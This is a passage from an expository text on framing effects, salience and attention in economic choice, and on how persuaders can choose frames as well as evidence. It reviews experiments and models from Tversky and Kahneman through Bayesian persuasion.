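Later studies that repeated the problem found the same effect, but smaller. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports an effect of 0.60 standard deviations across 36 samples totalling 6,271 people, compared with 1.13 in the original. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports an effect of 0.69 among 88,181 people in 47 countries.

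Expertise does not seem to protect people from framing effects. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes a study of two treatments for lung cancer. Surgery has the better five-year survival rate, but 10 patients in 100 die during or soon after it, and none die during radiation therapy. When the figures gave the number of survivors, 18 percent of people preferred radiation. When they gave the number of deaths, 44 percent did. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

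### Why standard theory ignores wording

These results violate description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a decision problem should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman note that this principle is so basic that theorists build it into how they define an option and rarely state it as an axiom.

Expected utility theory, for instance, treats each programme as a lottery, a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Programs A and C are both the lottery in which 200 people survive for certain, with utility u(200). Programs B and D are both the lottery with utility (1/3)u(600) + (2/3)u(0). A cautious person will choose the sure programme and a bold person will choose the gamble, but neither can switch between versions, because u depends only on the number of survivors. Similarly, the receiver's utility in Bayesian persuasion depends only on her action and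 the state.

When experiments contradicted other axioms of rational choice, many theorists replaced those axioms with weaker ones. Tversky and Kahneman argue that this will not work for description invariance, because a theory of rational choice requires it. They conclude that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate".

In their own descriptive theory, prospect theory, the wording sets a reference point from which people count gains and losses. Each additional life saved or lost matters less than the one before. Suppose that saving n people is worth √n and losing n people is worth −√n. When the wording describes lives saved, the sure programme is worth √200, or 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or 8.2. When it describes deaths, the sure programme is worth −20 and the gamble −16.3. (The full theory also gives losses more weight than gains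 and replaces probabilities with decision weights.) The frame here acts on utility because it changes the value of an outcome but not the stated probabilities. If value were proportional to the number of lives, the two programmes would be equally good under either wording.

### Choosing from a menu and a frame

In standard choice theory, a choice function gives the option a person picks from each menu A. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) replace it with an extended choice function, c(A, f), which gives the option she picks from menu A under frame f. A frame might be the order of names on a ballot or the option a website has ticked in advance. For someone who switches in the disease problem, A contains the same two programmes each time, but c(A, saved) is the sure programme and c(A, die) is the gamble.

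Suppose an observer sees which options a person sometimes picks from each menu, but never sees the frame. Salant and Rubinstein prove that her behaviour looks like the maximisation of a single transitive relation if two conditions hold:

- Each frame brings a particular ranking to mind, and she picks the option that is highest in that ranking.
- If she picks x from menu A under some frame and from menu B under some frame, then some frame also leads her to pick x from the two menus combined.

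The relation ranks x above y when she picks x over y under every frame. The options she sometimes picks from a menu are then those that no other option on the menu ranks above. The relation may leave some pairs unranked, such as the two disease programmes. A stronger version of the second condition guarantees a complete ranking.

A person who picks the best film when she is in a good mood and the worst when she is in a bad mood satisfies the first condition but not the second. Suppose she ranks three films x, y and z, from best to worst. She picks y over x in a bad mood and y over z in a good mood, but never picks y when all three are showing, and no single relation can produce this pattern.

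Even when a single relation exists, it may contain little information. Suppose a shopper multiplies each product's value by the number of advertisements she has seen for it and chooses the product with the highest result. If she has seen one advertisement for each, she chooses a product worth 10 over a product worth 4. If she has seen three for the product worth 4 and still only one for the other, she chooses the product worth 4, because 12 exceeds 10. Since enough advertising can make her choose any product, the relation ranks nothing above anything else. Another shopper considers only the first few products she notices. For her, the relation ranks one product above another only if she both notices it sooner and likes it more. Noticing and liking enter the relation in exactly the same way, so an observer cannot tell them apart without knowing how many products she considered. It is a separate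 question whether such a relation could measure her welfare.

An extended choice function contains no probabilities or utilities, so a modeller cannot use it to tell which of the two a frame affects. If the modeller assigns a utility function to each frame, a frame works like the prosecutor's speech, which changed the value w that the judge put on convicting the guilty. The framework can represent almost any response to wording, so it yields predictions only after the modeller restricts those responses.

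### Spelling out the possibilities

A frame can also change the list of possibilities a person has in mind. Ahn and Ergin (2010), in *Framing Contingencies*, model this with partition-dependent expected utility. A partition is a list of events that covers every possibility without overlap. Each event E has a weight ν(E), and the probability a person gives it depends on what else is on the list π:

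P(E) = ν(E) / (sum of ν(F) over all events F in π).

The decision maker then maximises expected utility with these probabilities. If the weight of an event always equals the total weight of its parts, splitting the event changes nothing and the model reduces to ordinary expected utility. But people often judge an event more likely when its parts are listed than when it is only named.

Suppose the judge gives "guilty" a weight of 3 and "innocent" a weight of 7, so her prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor then splits "guilty" into "acted alone" and "had an accomplice", to which she gives weights of 2.5 and 2. The total weight of guilt rises to 4.5, and its probability becomes 4.5/11.5, or 9/23. She now convicts as often as a judge with w = 1.5, so a prosecutor who designs his investigation for this new prior gets 75 percent of defendants convicted. The defence can do the same by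 listing several innocent explanations. If this raises the weight of innocence to 10.5 while "guilty" is not split, her prior probability of guilt falls to 2/9, and the prosecutor's best investigation gets 50 percent convicted.

In this model, the frame changes beliefs and leaves utility fixed. But Ahn and Ergin can separate beliefs from utility only because they assume, as Savage did, that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state. The change in beliefs is not Bayesian, because the lawyers have given the judge a longer list but no evidence.

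An experiment with gambles suggests that splitting events does affect choices. Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, in *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, define a frame for two gambles as a table of payoffs and probabilities. A table presents a gamble correctly if the probabilities listed for each payoff add up to that payoff's total probability. Several tables can therefore present the same gamble. They describe an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman used two such tables. The payoffs depended on the colour of a marble drawn from a box:

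| Option | Payoffs and their chances |
|---|---|
| A | $0 (90%), win $45 (6%), win $30 (1%), lose $15 (1%), lose $15 (2%) |
| B | $0 (90%), win $45 (6%), win $45 (1%), lose $10 (1%), lose $15 (2%) |
| C | $0 (90%), win $45 (6%), win $30 (1%), lose $15 (3%) |
| D | $0 (90%), win $45 (7%), lose $10 (1%), lose $15 (2%) |

C is the same gamble as A, and D is the same as B, except that equal payoffs are merged. B is plainly better than A, and all 88 participants chose it. But 58 percent chose C over D.

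An extreme version of partition-dependence, which gives every listed event the same weight, predicts both results. The five payoffs average $9 for A and $13 for B, while the four payoffs average $15 for C and $5 for D. The theory fits the experiment only loosely, because the experiment stated the exact probabilities and each gamble had its own box of marbles. Leland and colleagues instead explain the results by which payoffs stand out when they appear side by side.

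Partition-dependence does not explain the disease problem, because both versions divide the gamble into the same two possibilities, with chances of one third and two thirds. The versions differ only in how they describe the outcomes.

### Preferences over descriptions

Another approach treats descriptions as the things people accept or rank. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) model a person who considers propositions one at a time. If the propositions she has already accepted settle the next one, she accepts what they imply. Otherwise she follows her initial inclination.

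Someone facing the disease problem might be inclined to accept both "we must not risk saving nobody" and "we must not condemn 400 people to certain death". The first rules out the gamble and the second rules out the sure programme, so she cannot act on both. If the wording about lives saved brings the first proposition to mind first, she accepts it, chooses the sure programme and then has to reject the second. If the wording about deaths makes her consider the second proposition first, she chooses the gamble. The frame changes the order in which she considers the propositions, not her beliefs or utility, which the model doesn't include. The order matters only because her inclinations were already inconsistent.

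Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, start from a person's ranking of instructions such as "if at least 90 patients in 100 survive surgery, operate; otherwise use radiation". A patient may rank that instruction differently from the same one with the condition reworded as "if at most 10 patients in 100 die". They prove that if her rankings satisfy certain axioms, she behaves as if she were maximising expected utility over some set of states and outcomes. The theorist infers this set from her rankings instead of assuming it. It may include an impossible state in which at least 90 patients survive and more than 10 die, because she has not noticed that the two conditions are equivalent.

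The theorist derives the states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities all at once from how the decision maker ranks descriptions, so here too the frame does not act on beliefs or utility separately. This considerably complicates a theory of persuasion, because a sender would have to learn which possibilities the decision maker distinguishes before predicting her response to evidence.

Bourgeois-Gironde and Giraud (2009), in *Framing effects as violations of extensionality*, use Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which people rank propositions and logically equivalent propositions have the same value. The theory can still allow for framing effects, because "85 percent of patients survive" is not equivalent to "the doctor chose to tell me that 85 percent of patients survive." Bourgeois-Gironde and Giraud argue that responding to the frame is justified when the choice of words conveys relevant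 information. In that case the frame acts on beliefs, and the listener may be updating correctly.

### What a speaker's words reveal

The idea that frames convey information comes from the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie. Two statements are logically equivalent if each entails the other, but they are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from hearing one rather than the other. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a four-ounce cup that holds two ounces of water. People are more likely to call the cup "half empty" if it used to be full, so those words give a listener evidence that it was. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

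Sher and McKenzie also used this idea to explain an earlier finding. People playing research managers gave a team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie described either a strong or a weak team to other participants and asked them to report its record. Participants mentioned successes more often when the team was strong, so it is sensible for a manager to think better of a team when a report mentions its successes.

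Bayesian persuasion can represent this kind of framing without any change to the model, by treating the wording as a signal. Suppose a new treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than the usual one. Doctors describe it by its survival rate 80 percent of the time if it is better and 40 percent of the time if it is worse. Otherwise they give the death rate. A patient who hears the survival rate should raise her probability that the treatment is better from 1/2 to 2/3, and one who hears the death rate should lower it to 1/4. Doctors give the survival rate 60 percent of the time overall, so the average of these updated probabilities is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 1/2, which equals the prior, as Bayes plausibility requires.

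Experimenters assign frames at random, but as with the photographs in the South African lender's letters, that does not stop people from drawing inferences.

Information leakage explains reactions to a single option better than it explains the disease problem, in which both programmes have the same kind of wording. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that leakage could explain the disease problem only if the wording about lives saved revealed something that favours the sure programme over the gamble, and that nobody has established that it does.

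### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

The psychologist David Mandel argues that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". The sure programme would then save 200 or more people in one version and 200 or fewer in the other, so it would make sense to choose differently. In one of Mandel's experiments, the framing effect appeared among people who read the number as a minimum but not among those who read it as exact. According to Data Colada, Mandel also predicted that adding "exactly" would eliminate the effect.

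Another way to remove the ambiguity is to state both halves of each outcome, for example that 200 people are saved and 400 are not. Several small studies found no framing effect with complete descriptions, but *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) found one among 477 American adults who read such descriptions. Another 118 read the standard descriptions. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

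| Share of choices for the gamble | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Standard descriptions | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Complete descriptions | 25.0% | 34.9% |

Complete descriptions reduced the effect from about 24 percentage points to 10. If the "at least" reading were the whole explanation, the effect should have disappeared. That reading may not even explain the reduction, because DeKay shows that a rival account, in which people respond to how positive or negative each description sounds, makes the same predictions for these descriptions. McKenzie and colleagues add that "at least" is an implausible reading when the sure option is an amount of money, and gambles for money produce the same reversals.

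### Can it be rational to follow the frame?

If the wordings really are equivalent, a person who responds to them differently seems to have made a mistake. Kahneman wrote that people who show framing effects wish their minds could avoid them, but the evidence is less clear. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Frisch of people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently. In one experiment, 69 percent of them agreed that the two versions should get the same answer, and in another, 47 percent did.

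McKenzie and colleagues also gave people both versions of a similar problem, and about 20 percent answered the two differently. After learning that only the wording differed, participants rated how reasonable it was to give different answers, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.3 among those who had done so and 0.1 among the others. Arguments for and against description invariance barely changed either group's ratings. These results cover only the 53 percent of participants who passed a comprehension test, and McKenzie and colleagues note that researchers using another method got rather different results.

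They defend switching by arguing that rational people can have incomplete preferences. Someone may have no view on whether saving 200 people for certain is better than a one-third chance of saving 600. If she then picks the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other, neither choice goes against anything she values, so on this view she makes no error. But whoever words the question may then determine which programme she picks.

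The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Frame It Again* (2020), arguing that a rational person can hold conflicting preferences under different frames. In one of his examples, the Greek king Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis so that his fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers obeying Artemis to failing his men, and he prefers failing his men to murdering his daughter, although he knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks hard decisions require the ability to see an option from several perspectives and compare them.

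One reply is that such preferences can be exploited. Agamemnon would pay something to fail his men instead of murdering his daughter, and then pay again to obey Artemis instead of failing his men. He would end up doing what he had paid to avoid. If he refuses the second trade because he sees where it leads, his preferences no longer guide his choice. Another reply is that he can combine the two descriptions. The act both obeys Artemis and kills his daughter, and he has to decide how much each fact matters. If he can't decide, his preferences are incomplete rather than conflicting.

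The argument also does little to defend the students in the disease problem, because each of them saw only one version and so could not compare perspectives. McKenzie and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Bermúdez, note that he does not explain simple effects of this kind by shifts in perspective.

A theory that permits some framing effects still has to limit them. Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, discusses theories that attempt this. One natural limit is that a frame should never lead someone to choose an option that is worse in every respect. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) describe people whose choices broke this limit. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 percent chance of $1,000, and most preferred a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. The 73 percent who made both choices had in effect accepted a 25 percent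 chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected add up to a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When another 86 people saw the combined gambles, all of them chose the better one. Incomplete or conflicting values cannot justify the first group's choices, since nobody in it would have been undecided about an extra $10.

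## How does drawing attention to one feature change a choice?

A message can change a choice by drawing attention to one feature of the options, without redescribing them or revealing anything about them. The poster by the commuter's door, for example, made her give more weight to getting wet as she left the house.

Economists model this by giving each feature a decision weight. If an option has K features, and u₁ to u_K are their values to the person choosing, she picks the option with the highest total

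w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + … + w_K·u_K.

In these models, attention changes the weight a person gives each feature, while her values and her beliefs about what each option offers stay the same. If her choices did not depend on her attention, every weight would be 1. The main theories differ on what makes a weight rise or fall.

### Two bottles of wine

In *Salience and Consumer Choice*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013) describe a shopper choosing between two bottles of red wine. She values the better one at $30 and the other at $20. In a shop they cost $20 and $10, so either would give her a surplus of $10. In a restaurant they cost $60 and $50, so either would give her a surplus of −$30. If she weighed quality and price equally, she would be indifferent between the bottles in both places. But in the model, she buys the cheaper bottle in the shop and the better one in the restaurant.

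A feature is salient when it stands out from the average for that feature among the options on offer. For a feature at level a, with an average of ā, Bordalo and colleagues suggest measuring salience by

σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (a + ā).

A feature becomes more salient as its value moves further from the average, but the same distance adds less salience when the numbers are large. A $10 difference is easier to notice between $10 and $20 than between $50 and $60.

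For each bottle, the more salient of the two features gets a weight of 2/(1 + δ) and the other gets 2δ/(1 + δ). The discount factor δ is at most 1, and the lower it is, the more the shopper neglects the less salient feature. If δ is 0.5, the weights are 4/3 and 2/3. The better bottle in the shop is then worth 2/3 × 30 − 4/3 × 20, or −6.7.

| | Salience of quality | Salience of price | Weighted value |
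|---|---|---|---|
| Better bottle, shop | 0.09 | 0.14 | −6.7 |
| Cheaper bottle, shop | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Better bottle, restaurant | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Cheaper bottle, restaurant | 0.11 | 0.05 | −6.7 |

Price is salient for both bottles in the shop, and quality is salient for both in the restaurant. Bordalo and colleagues prove that when all the options give the same unweighted surplus, the buyer picks the one with the highest ratio of quality to price. The cheaper bottle has the higher ratio in the shop (2 versus 1.5), and the better bottle has the higher ratio in the restaurant (0.5 versus 0.4).

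The example leaves out the option of ordering no wine. At the restaurant's prices, a diner who weighed quality and price equally would order none.

### Wider ranges

In *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, Kőszegi and Szeidl (2013) assume that people focus on the features in which their options differ most. A feature therefore gets more weight when the gap between its best and worst values among the options is wider.

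In one of their examples, a buyer can pay for a laptop with $899 now or with 24 monthly payments of $39, which add up to $936. Kőszegi and Szeidl treat each payment date as a separate feature and ignore interest. Today's payment has a range of 899, and each later payment has a range of 39. If g is the weight for a given range, the buyer chooses the instalments when

g(899) × 899 > g(39) × 936.

She will therefore pay the extra $37 if she gives the large payment just over 4 percent more weight than a small one. She would not make this mistake if the choice were between $899 now and $936 in a month, because each option would then have one large payment, and extra weight on the larger one would only strengthen her preference for paying less.

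Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, use the same kind of formula but assume instead that a wider range lowers a feature's weight, because a fixed difference looks smaller beside larger ones. A $5,000 difference in salary probably matters more to someone whose job offers run from $108,000 to $113,000 than to someone whose offers run from $68,000 to $153,000. They also assume that the weight falls more slowly than the range grows, so a person who likes apples more than oranges will still choose an apple over an orange.

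The two bottles of wine show how the theories differ. Quality and price each have a range of 10 in both the shop and the restaurant, so neither focusing nor relative thinking predicts that the shopper will switch. Now suppose the shop adds a third bottle that costs $30 and that she values at $30. She has no reason to buy it, since an equally good bottle costs $20, but it doubles the range of prices and leaves the range of quality unchanged.

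| | Shop | Restaurant | Shop with a third bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Cheaper bottle | Better bottle | Better bottle |
| Focusing | Indifferent | Indifferent | Cheaper bottle |
| Relative thinking | Indifferent | Indifferent | Better bottle |

Salience theory and relative thinking make the same prediction about the third bottle for different reasons. In relative thinking, the third bottle widens the range of prices, which makes price count for less. In salience theory, it raises the average price to $20, which is what the better bottle costs, so the better bottle's price no longer stands out.

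### Which theory do experiments support?

Several experiments support relative thinking. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products and found that people bought more when higher prices widened the price range. Somerville estimates that adding a seemingly irrelevant option made the average participant willing to pay about 17 percent more.

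Bushong and colleagues asked people to imagine spending 30 minutes in a store and finding the phone they wanted for $500. One group had expected a price between $490 and $510 and a visit of 5 to 55 minutes. The other had expected a price between $190 and $810 and a visit of 15 to 45 minutes. The first group was more willing to fill out a 15-minute survey to save $5, as relative thinking predicts. The choice was imaginary, but Bushong and colleagues found a similar effect when people ranked paid work contracts.

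Other experiments favour focusing. *Range Effects in Economic Choice* (Bondi, Csaba and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues in which people could work extra time over several days for a single bonus. Concentrating the reward in one payment while spreading out the work made people 22.4 percent more willing to work than standard theories of discounting could explain.

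Bondi and colleagues tested whether the number of features explains the conflict, as Bushong and colleagues had suggested. A person may be able to consider two features and judge each difference against its range, but when there are many she may look only at those that vary most. Participants ranked four work contracts. Two were the same for everyone. One paid £2.20 for counting symbols in 9 images, and the other paid £2.70 for counting them in 12. The remaining two contracts widened either the range of pay (£0.10 to £4.80) or the range of work (1 to 20 images). In a more complex version, every contract also included two other kinds of task.

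| Share preferring the lower-paid of the two fixed contracts | Wide range of work | Wide range of pay | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | 48.1% | 47.3% | 0.9 |
| Four features | 43.4% | 30.5% | 12.9 |
| Two features, bonus for deciding within 30 seconds | 59.1% | 49.6% | 9.5 |

With four features, a wide range of pay made people care more about pay, as focusing theory predicts. With two features and no time pressure, the range had no detectable effect. Bushong and colleagues, however, found a relative-thinking effect of about 10 points with a similar design. Salience theory predicts no difference in any row, because the added contracts did not change average pay or the average amount of work.

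The evidence about the number of features is fairly strong, with about 400 people in each group. The evidence about time pressure is weaker because Bondi and colleagues added that test after seeing their first results, and the difference between the effects with and without time pressure could be due to chance (p = 0.08). But the time-pressure result fits an earlier experiment they describe, in which Andersson and colleagues found that making people wait before answering weakened the focusing effect.

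Range is probably not all that matters. In *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, Daviet and Webb (2019) added an unattractive option that lay within the existing ranges. If only range mattered, this would not have affected how people chose between the original options, but it did.

Because of this disagreement, a sender such as a wine shop can't tell from theory alone whether adding an expensive bottle will make its customers care more or less about price.

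### How a sender can direct attention

*Salience*, a later review by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021), names three things that draw attention: contrast with the surroundings, surprise, and prominence. A sender can use all three.

The third bottle of wine works by contrast. In salience theory, adding an overpriced bottle can shift customers from the cheaper wine to the better one, but not the other way. Bordalo and colleagues cite Heath and Chatterjee's survey of experiments, which found this pattern.

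A sender can also combine or divide costs. Leonard Savage observed that a person might pay $17,500 for a car with a radio instead of $17,000 for one without, but refuse to pay $500 for the radio after agreeing to buy the car. In salience theory, the radio's price has a salience of 250/750, or 0.33, when the buyer compares buying the radio separately with buying nothing. When she compares the two cars, the salience of the price is 250/34,750, or less than 0.01. Dividing a cost can have a similar effect in the focusing model. A salesman might describe the laptop's instalments as $1.28 a day, while a friend might point out that they come to $936. Kőszegi and Szeidl think both descriptions could change the buyer's choice, though they doubt that 0.09 cents a minute would work. Their model takes the list of features as given, so it cannot predict which description she will adopt.

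The diner chose the better bottle because she compared the restaurant's prices only with each other. If she had expected shop prices and included them in her average, the reference price would be $35 instead of $55. Price would then be salient for both bottles, and she would choose the cheaper one. A restaurant that warns customers about its prices could therefore sell more of its better wine. The warning gives them information, but it changes their choice by changing how much weight they give to price. In *Memory, Attention and Choice*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2015) use a similar model to explain why people may react too much or too little when they learn of a hidden tax or maintenance cost.

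The simplest way to draw attention to a feature is to name it. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, tested this with 590 people, who made 80 choices between two options. One option paid a sum of money and included a lottery ticket. The other had six features, three kinds of coin and three coloured boxes, each of which added a few cents to the payment. Because the value of every feature was known, Conlon knew how much weight each should get. Before any messages, participants responded about twice as strongly to the coins as to the boxes.

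Some participants then began to see a message about one feature, such as "Remember, 12 pennies add $0.12!" Conlon told them that the feature had been chosen at random, and they had to show that they understood this. The South African lender's clients had no such assurance about the photographs.

The messages still changed their choices. Adding 10 cents to a feature's value made people 7.4 percentage points more likely to choose that option without a message, and 12.5 points more likely with a message about the feature. The effect was just as large among people who could correctly state what every coin and colour was worth. A message about a box may have saved them the effort of recalling what its colour was worth, but messages about coins also had an effect, and people don't need a reminder that 12 pennies are worth 12 cents.

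Participants responded about 10 percent less to the other features, and these losses added up to three-quarters of the gain. People seem to have a roughly fixed amount of attention to divide, which may limit a sender in a way that Bayes plausibility does not. In the wine model, the two weights always add up to 2, and one can be at most 1/δ times the other. If the judge weighed convicting the guilty against acquitting the innocent in this way and δ were 2/3, w could not exceed 1.5, and the prosecutor could get at most 75 percent of defendants convicted.

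The messages also made people 2.2 percentage points more likely to choose the option with the named feature, although the news about that feature was not good on average. Conlon attributes this to people leaving neglected features out when they add up an option's value. Suppose a box adds 10 cents on average. Reminding someone of a box she has overlooked will make the option more attractive on average if she had counted the box as zero, but not if she had assumed it adds 10 cents.

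Drawing attention to a feature can increase demand even when the news about it is bad. On average, participants thought the lottery ticket had a 27 percent chance of winning, but the true chance was about 10 percent. Telling them the true chance made them 5.1 percentage points more likely to choose the option with the ticket. Mentioning the ticket without its odds made them 9.1 percentage points more likely to choose it. An economist who inferred their preferences from the first result would conclude that they preferred worse odds.

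A message still affected choices after it disappeared from the screen, but not after a message about another feature replaced it. The last speaker may therefore have the advantage when messages work by directing attention. By contrast, when Ariely and colleagues suggested prices for unpleasant noises, the first price had the most influence.

### Reminders outside the laboratory

VoxDev's *Reminders to parents can improve student outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with about 19,300 ninth-grade students in São Paulo. Some parents received text messages with facts about their child, such as how many maths classes she had missed. Others received messages such as "It is important that Nina attends every math class." A third group received no messages.

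The messages with facts raised attendance by about 2 percentage points and test scores by about 0.1 standard deviations. The messages without facts had 89 to 126 percent of that effect, depending on the outcome, although they did not make parents' estimates of attendance more accurate. Parents in both groups reported asking their children about school more often.

Beliefs may still have played a part. A parent who gets a text about attendance might suspect that her child has been missing classes. In an earlier paper on the experiment, *Are the Effects of Informational Interventions Driven by Salience?*, Bettinger, Cunha and colleagues (2021) report that both kinds of message made parents more accurate about changes in their children's grades. They suggest that the messages drew parents' attention to school and the parents then found things out for themselves. If so, attention changed first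 and beliefs followed, and a model of persuasion would need to include both.

Some models of persuasion use "attention" to mean the effort of taking in information. In Dall'Ara (2025), *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver*, a receiver updates her beliefs only if she makes an effort, and the sender designs the evidence accordingly. Serra-Garcia found in an experiment that when writers were rewarded for attracting attention, interested readers became better informed, but the majority, who did not seek out more information, knew less and held more biased beliefs. These are effects on belief, and Bayesian persuasion can account for at least the first. Researchers at Peking University have registered an experiment, *What Drives Salience vs. Rational Inattention?* (2026), to find out when investors choosing funds look at whatever stands out and when they direct their limited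 attention to what seems worth knowing.

### Is a change of weight a change of preference?

A message that changes decision weights changes preferences in the sense defined earlier. But the theories usually treat the unweighted values as the person's true utility and the weights as a distortion of it. Kőszegi and Szeidl assume this explicitly, arguing that attention affects the choice but not the experience that follows. Someone deciding between California and the Midwest may think mostly about the weather, but once she lives in California she will rarely think about the weather in the Midwest.

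They cite a study of students randomly assigned to university dormitories. The students expected their happiness to depend on features that varied a lot between dormitories, such as location, and not on features that varied little, such as social life. Their actual happiness did not follow this pattern. Bushong and colleagues also assume that relative thinking affects choices but not experience, though they warn that their formula may not be suitable for comparing a person's welfare across different sets of options.

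Some of the supposed distortion may be real enjoyment. Richard Thaler has argued that people take pleasure in getting a good deal, apart from the thing they buy. If the diner enjoys her wine more because it seemed a bargain, leaving that pleasure out would understate her utility. Bordalo and colleagues assume that she gets no such pleasure and that the bargain only draws her attention to quality. She chooses the same wine either way, so telling the two explanations apart would require evidence of how much she enjoys it.

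The context may instead have given the shopper information without changing her weights. Bordalo and colleagues note that Birger Wernerfelt and Emir Kamenica, who co-wrote *Bayesian Persuasion*, have each explained the effect of an added option in this way. Because a shopkeeper does not choose his stock at random, a shopper who sees a $30 bottle may infer that the shop's customers care about good wine, and that the $20 bottle is worth having. Conlon's messages were random, so they leave little room for such an inference.

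Even if people have a true utility, drawing attention to a feature does not necessarily move their choices away from it. Conlon's participants should have cared equally about a cent from a box and a cent from a coin. Without messages, they responded to boxes only 53 percent as strongly as to coins. A message about a coin lowered this to 31 percent. A message about a box raised the response to that box to 147 percent of the response to coins, which replaced one error with another of about the same size. Because participants already weighted the features unequally without a message, a sender who wanted to help would have needed to know how much attention each feature was getting. The researchers in São Paulo similarly caution that whether a reminder helps parents depends partly on what it makes them stop thinking about.

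Conlon could measure these errors because every feature paid cash, and the students could learn what their dormitories were like by living in them. If the speech makes the judge act as though w were 1.5 when it should be 1, she has no comparable way to find out after the verdict. If she never had a settled w, there may be no undistorted weight for an economist to recover.

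## What can a sender gain by choosing the frame as well as the facts?

A sender can often choose how to present a decision as well as what evidence to produce. How much the sender gains from choosing the frame depends on what the frame changes in the receiver. In some economic models, it changes only her beliefs, so these models stay close to Bayesian persuasion. In others, a message changes her attitude to risk or how much she values a product.

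### A slogan that sets the prior

In the model of Dütting and colleagues, a frame sets the receiver's prior. Their example is a clothing brand that chooses one slogan for a whole line of products (the frame) and then a discount for each product (the signal). The slogan is the same for good and bad products, so it carries no evidence about any of them. The discounts do, because shoppers can learn from past sales which products the brand tends to mark down. The brand chooses the slogan but not what shoppers will believe after reading it.

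The value of a frame depends heavily on whether the sender can redesign the signal to suit it. Suppose the prosecutor's original investigation gets 60 percent of defendants convicted when the judge's prior is 0.3. If a clumsy opening statement lowers her prior to 0.299 and he cannot change the investigation, a "guilty" report leaves her belief in guilt just short of 0.5 and she convicts nobody. If he can adjust the investigation to the new prior, he still gets 59.9 percent convicted. If the opening statement instead raises her prior to 0.35, an adjusted investigation gets 68 percent convicted, while the original one still gets 60.

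Dütting and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the signal is fixed and at least one message can occur in every state, then for almost all utility functions the sender's payoff jumps at some prior. If he chooses the frame and the signal together, his payoff changes smoothly as long as the receiver's prior rules out no state. This matters because he can only estimate what a slogan will make people believe. A tiny error can lose him everything when the signal is fixed, but if he can adjust the signal, he can leave a small safety margin that keeps his loss at most proportional to the error.

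Choosing the frame and the signal together also makes the best plan easier to compute. With a short list of slogans, the sender can try each one, but language offers too many for that. Dütting and colleagues therefore let him choose any prior within some range. If the signal is fixed, finding the best prior is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows one. Even a close approximation is hard to find, because the same prior applies to every message, and one that helps with one message may hurt with another. If the sender can also choose the signal, he can approximate the best plan reasonably efficiently. He can even compute it exactly and quickly when he can induce any prior and cares only about the receiver's action. In the judge's case, the best plan is trivial, since the prosecutor convinces her before the trial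 that most defendants are guilty and then produces no evidence.

Once the slogan is fixed, the sender faces a receiver whose prior differs from his own. Alonso and Câmara (2016) had already studied this situation in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*. In their main example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects.

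| | Benefit 1 | Benefit 1.5 | Benefit 2 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's prior | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Bureaucrat's prior | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.7 |

The politician thinks the bureaucrat is already too optimistic, and she expects that revealing the truth would lower his effort to 1.1 on average. But she can order a test that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. His effort falls to 1.5 if it is and rises to 1.83 if it isn't. She thinks the second result is 90 percent likely, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. If they had shared a prior, no test could have changed the average she expected. Alonso and Câmara prove that when the receiver acts on an expected value in this way and there are at least three states, the sender can almost always find a test that benefits her. A slogan that distorts someone's prior may therefore also make evidence more useful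 to the sender.

Dütting and colleagues used language models to predict how people will respond to a slogan. They invented an outdoor brand, Himalaya, that wants to sell to shoppers who care mainly about style. Each of its products is either chic or functional and either durable or not, which makes four types. They asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 what such a shopper would believe after reading the clothing company Patagonia's text for its outerwear. They also showed the text to 55 people, asked them which product type was more likely in every possible pair, and converted the answers into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the probabilities from the survey, and Claude's put the four types in the same order.

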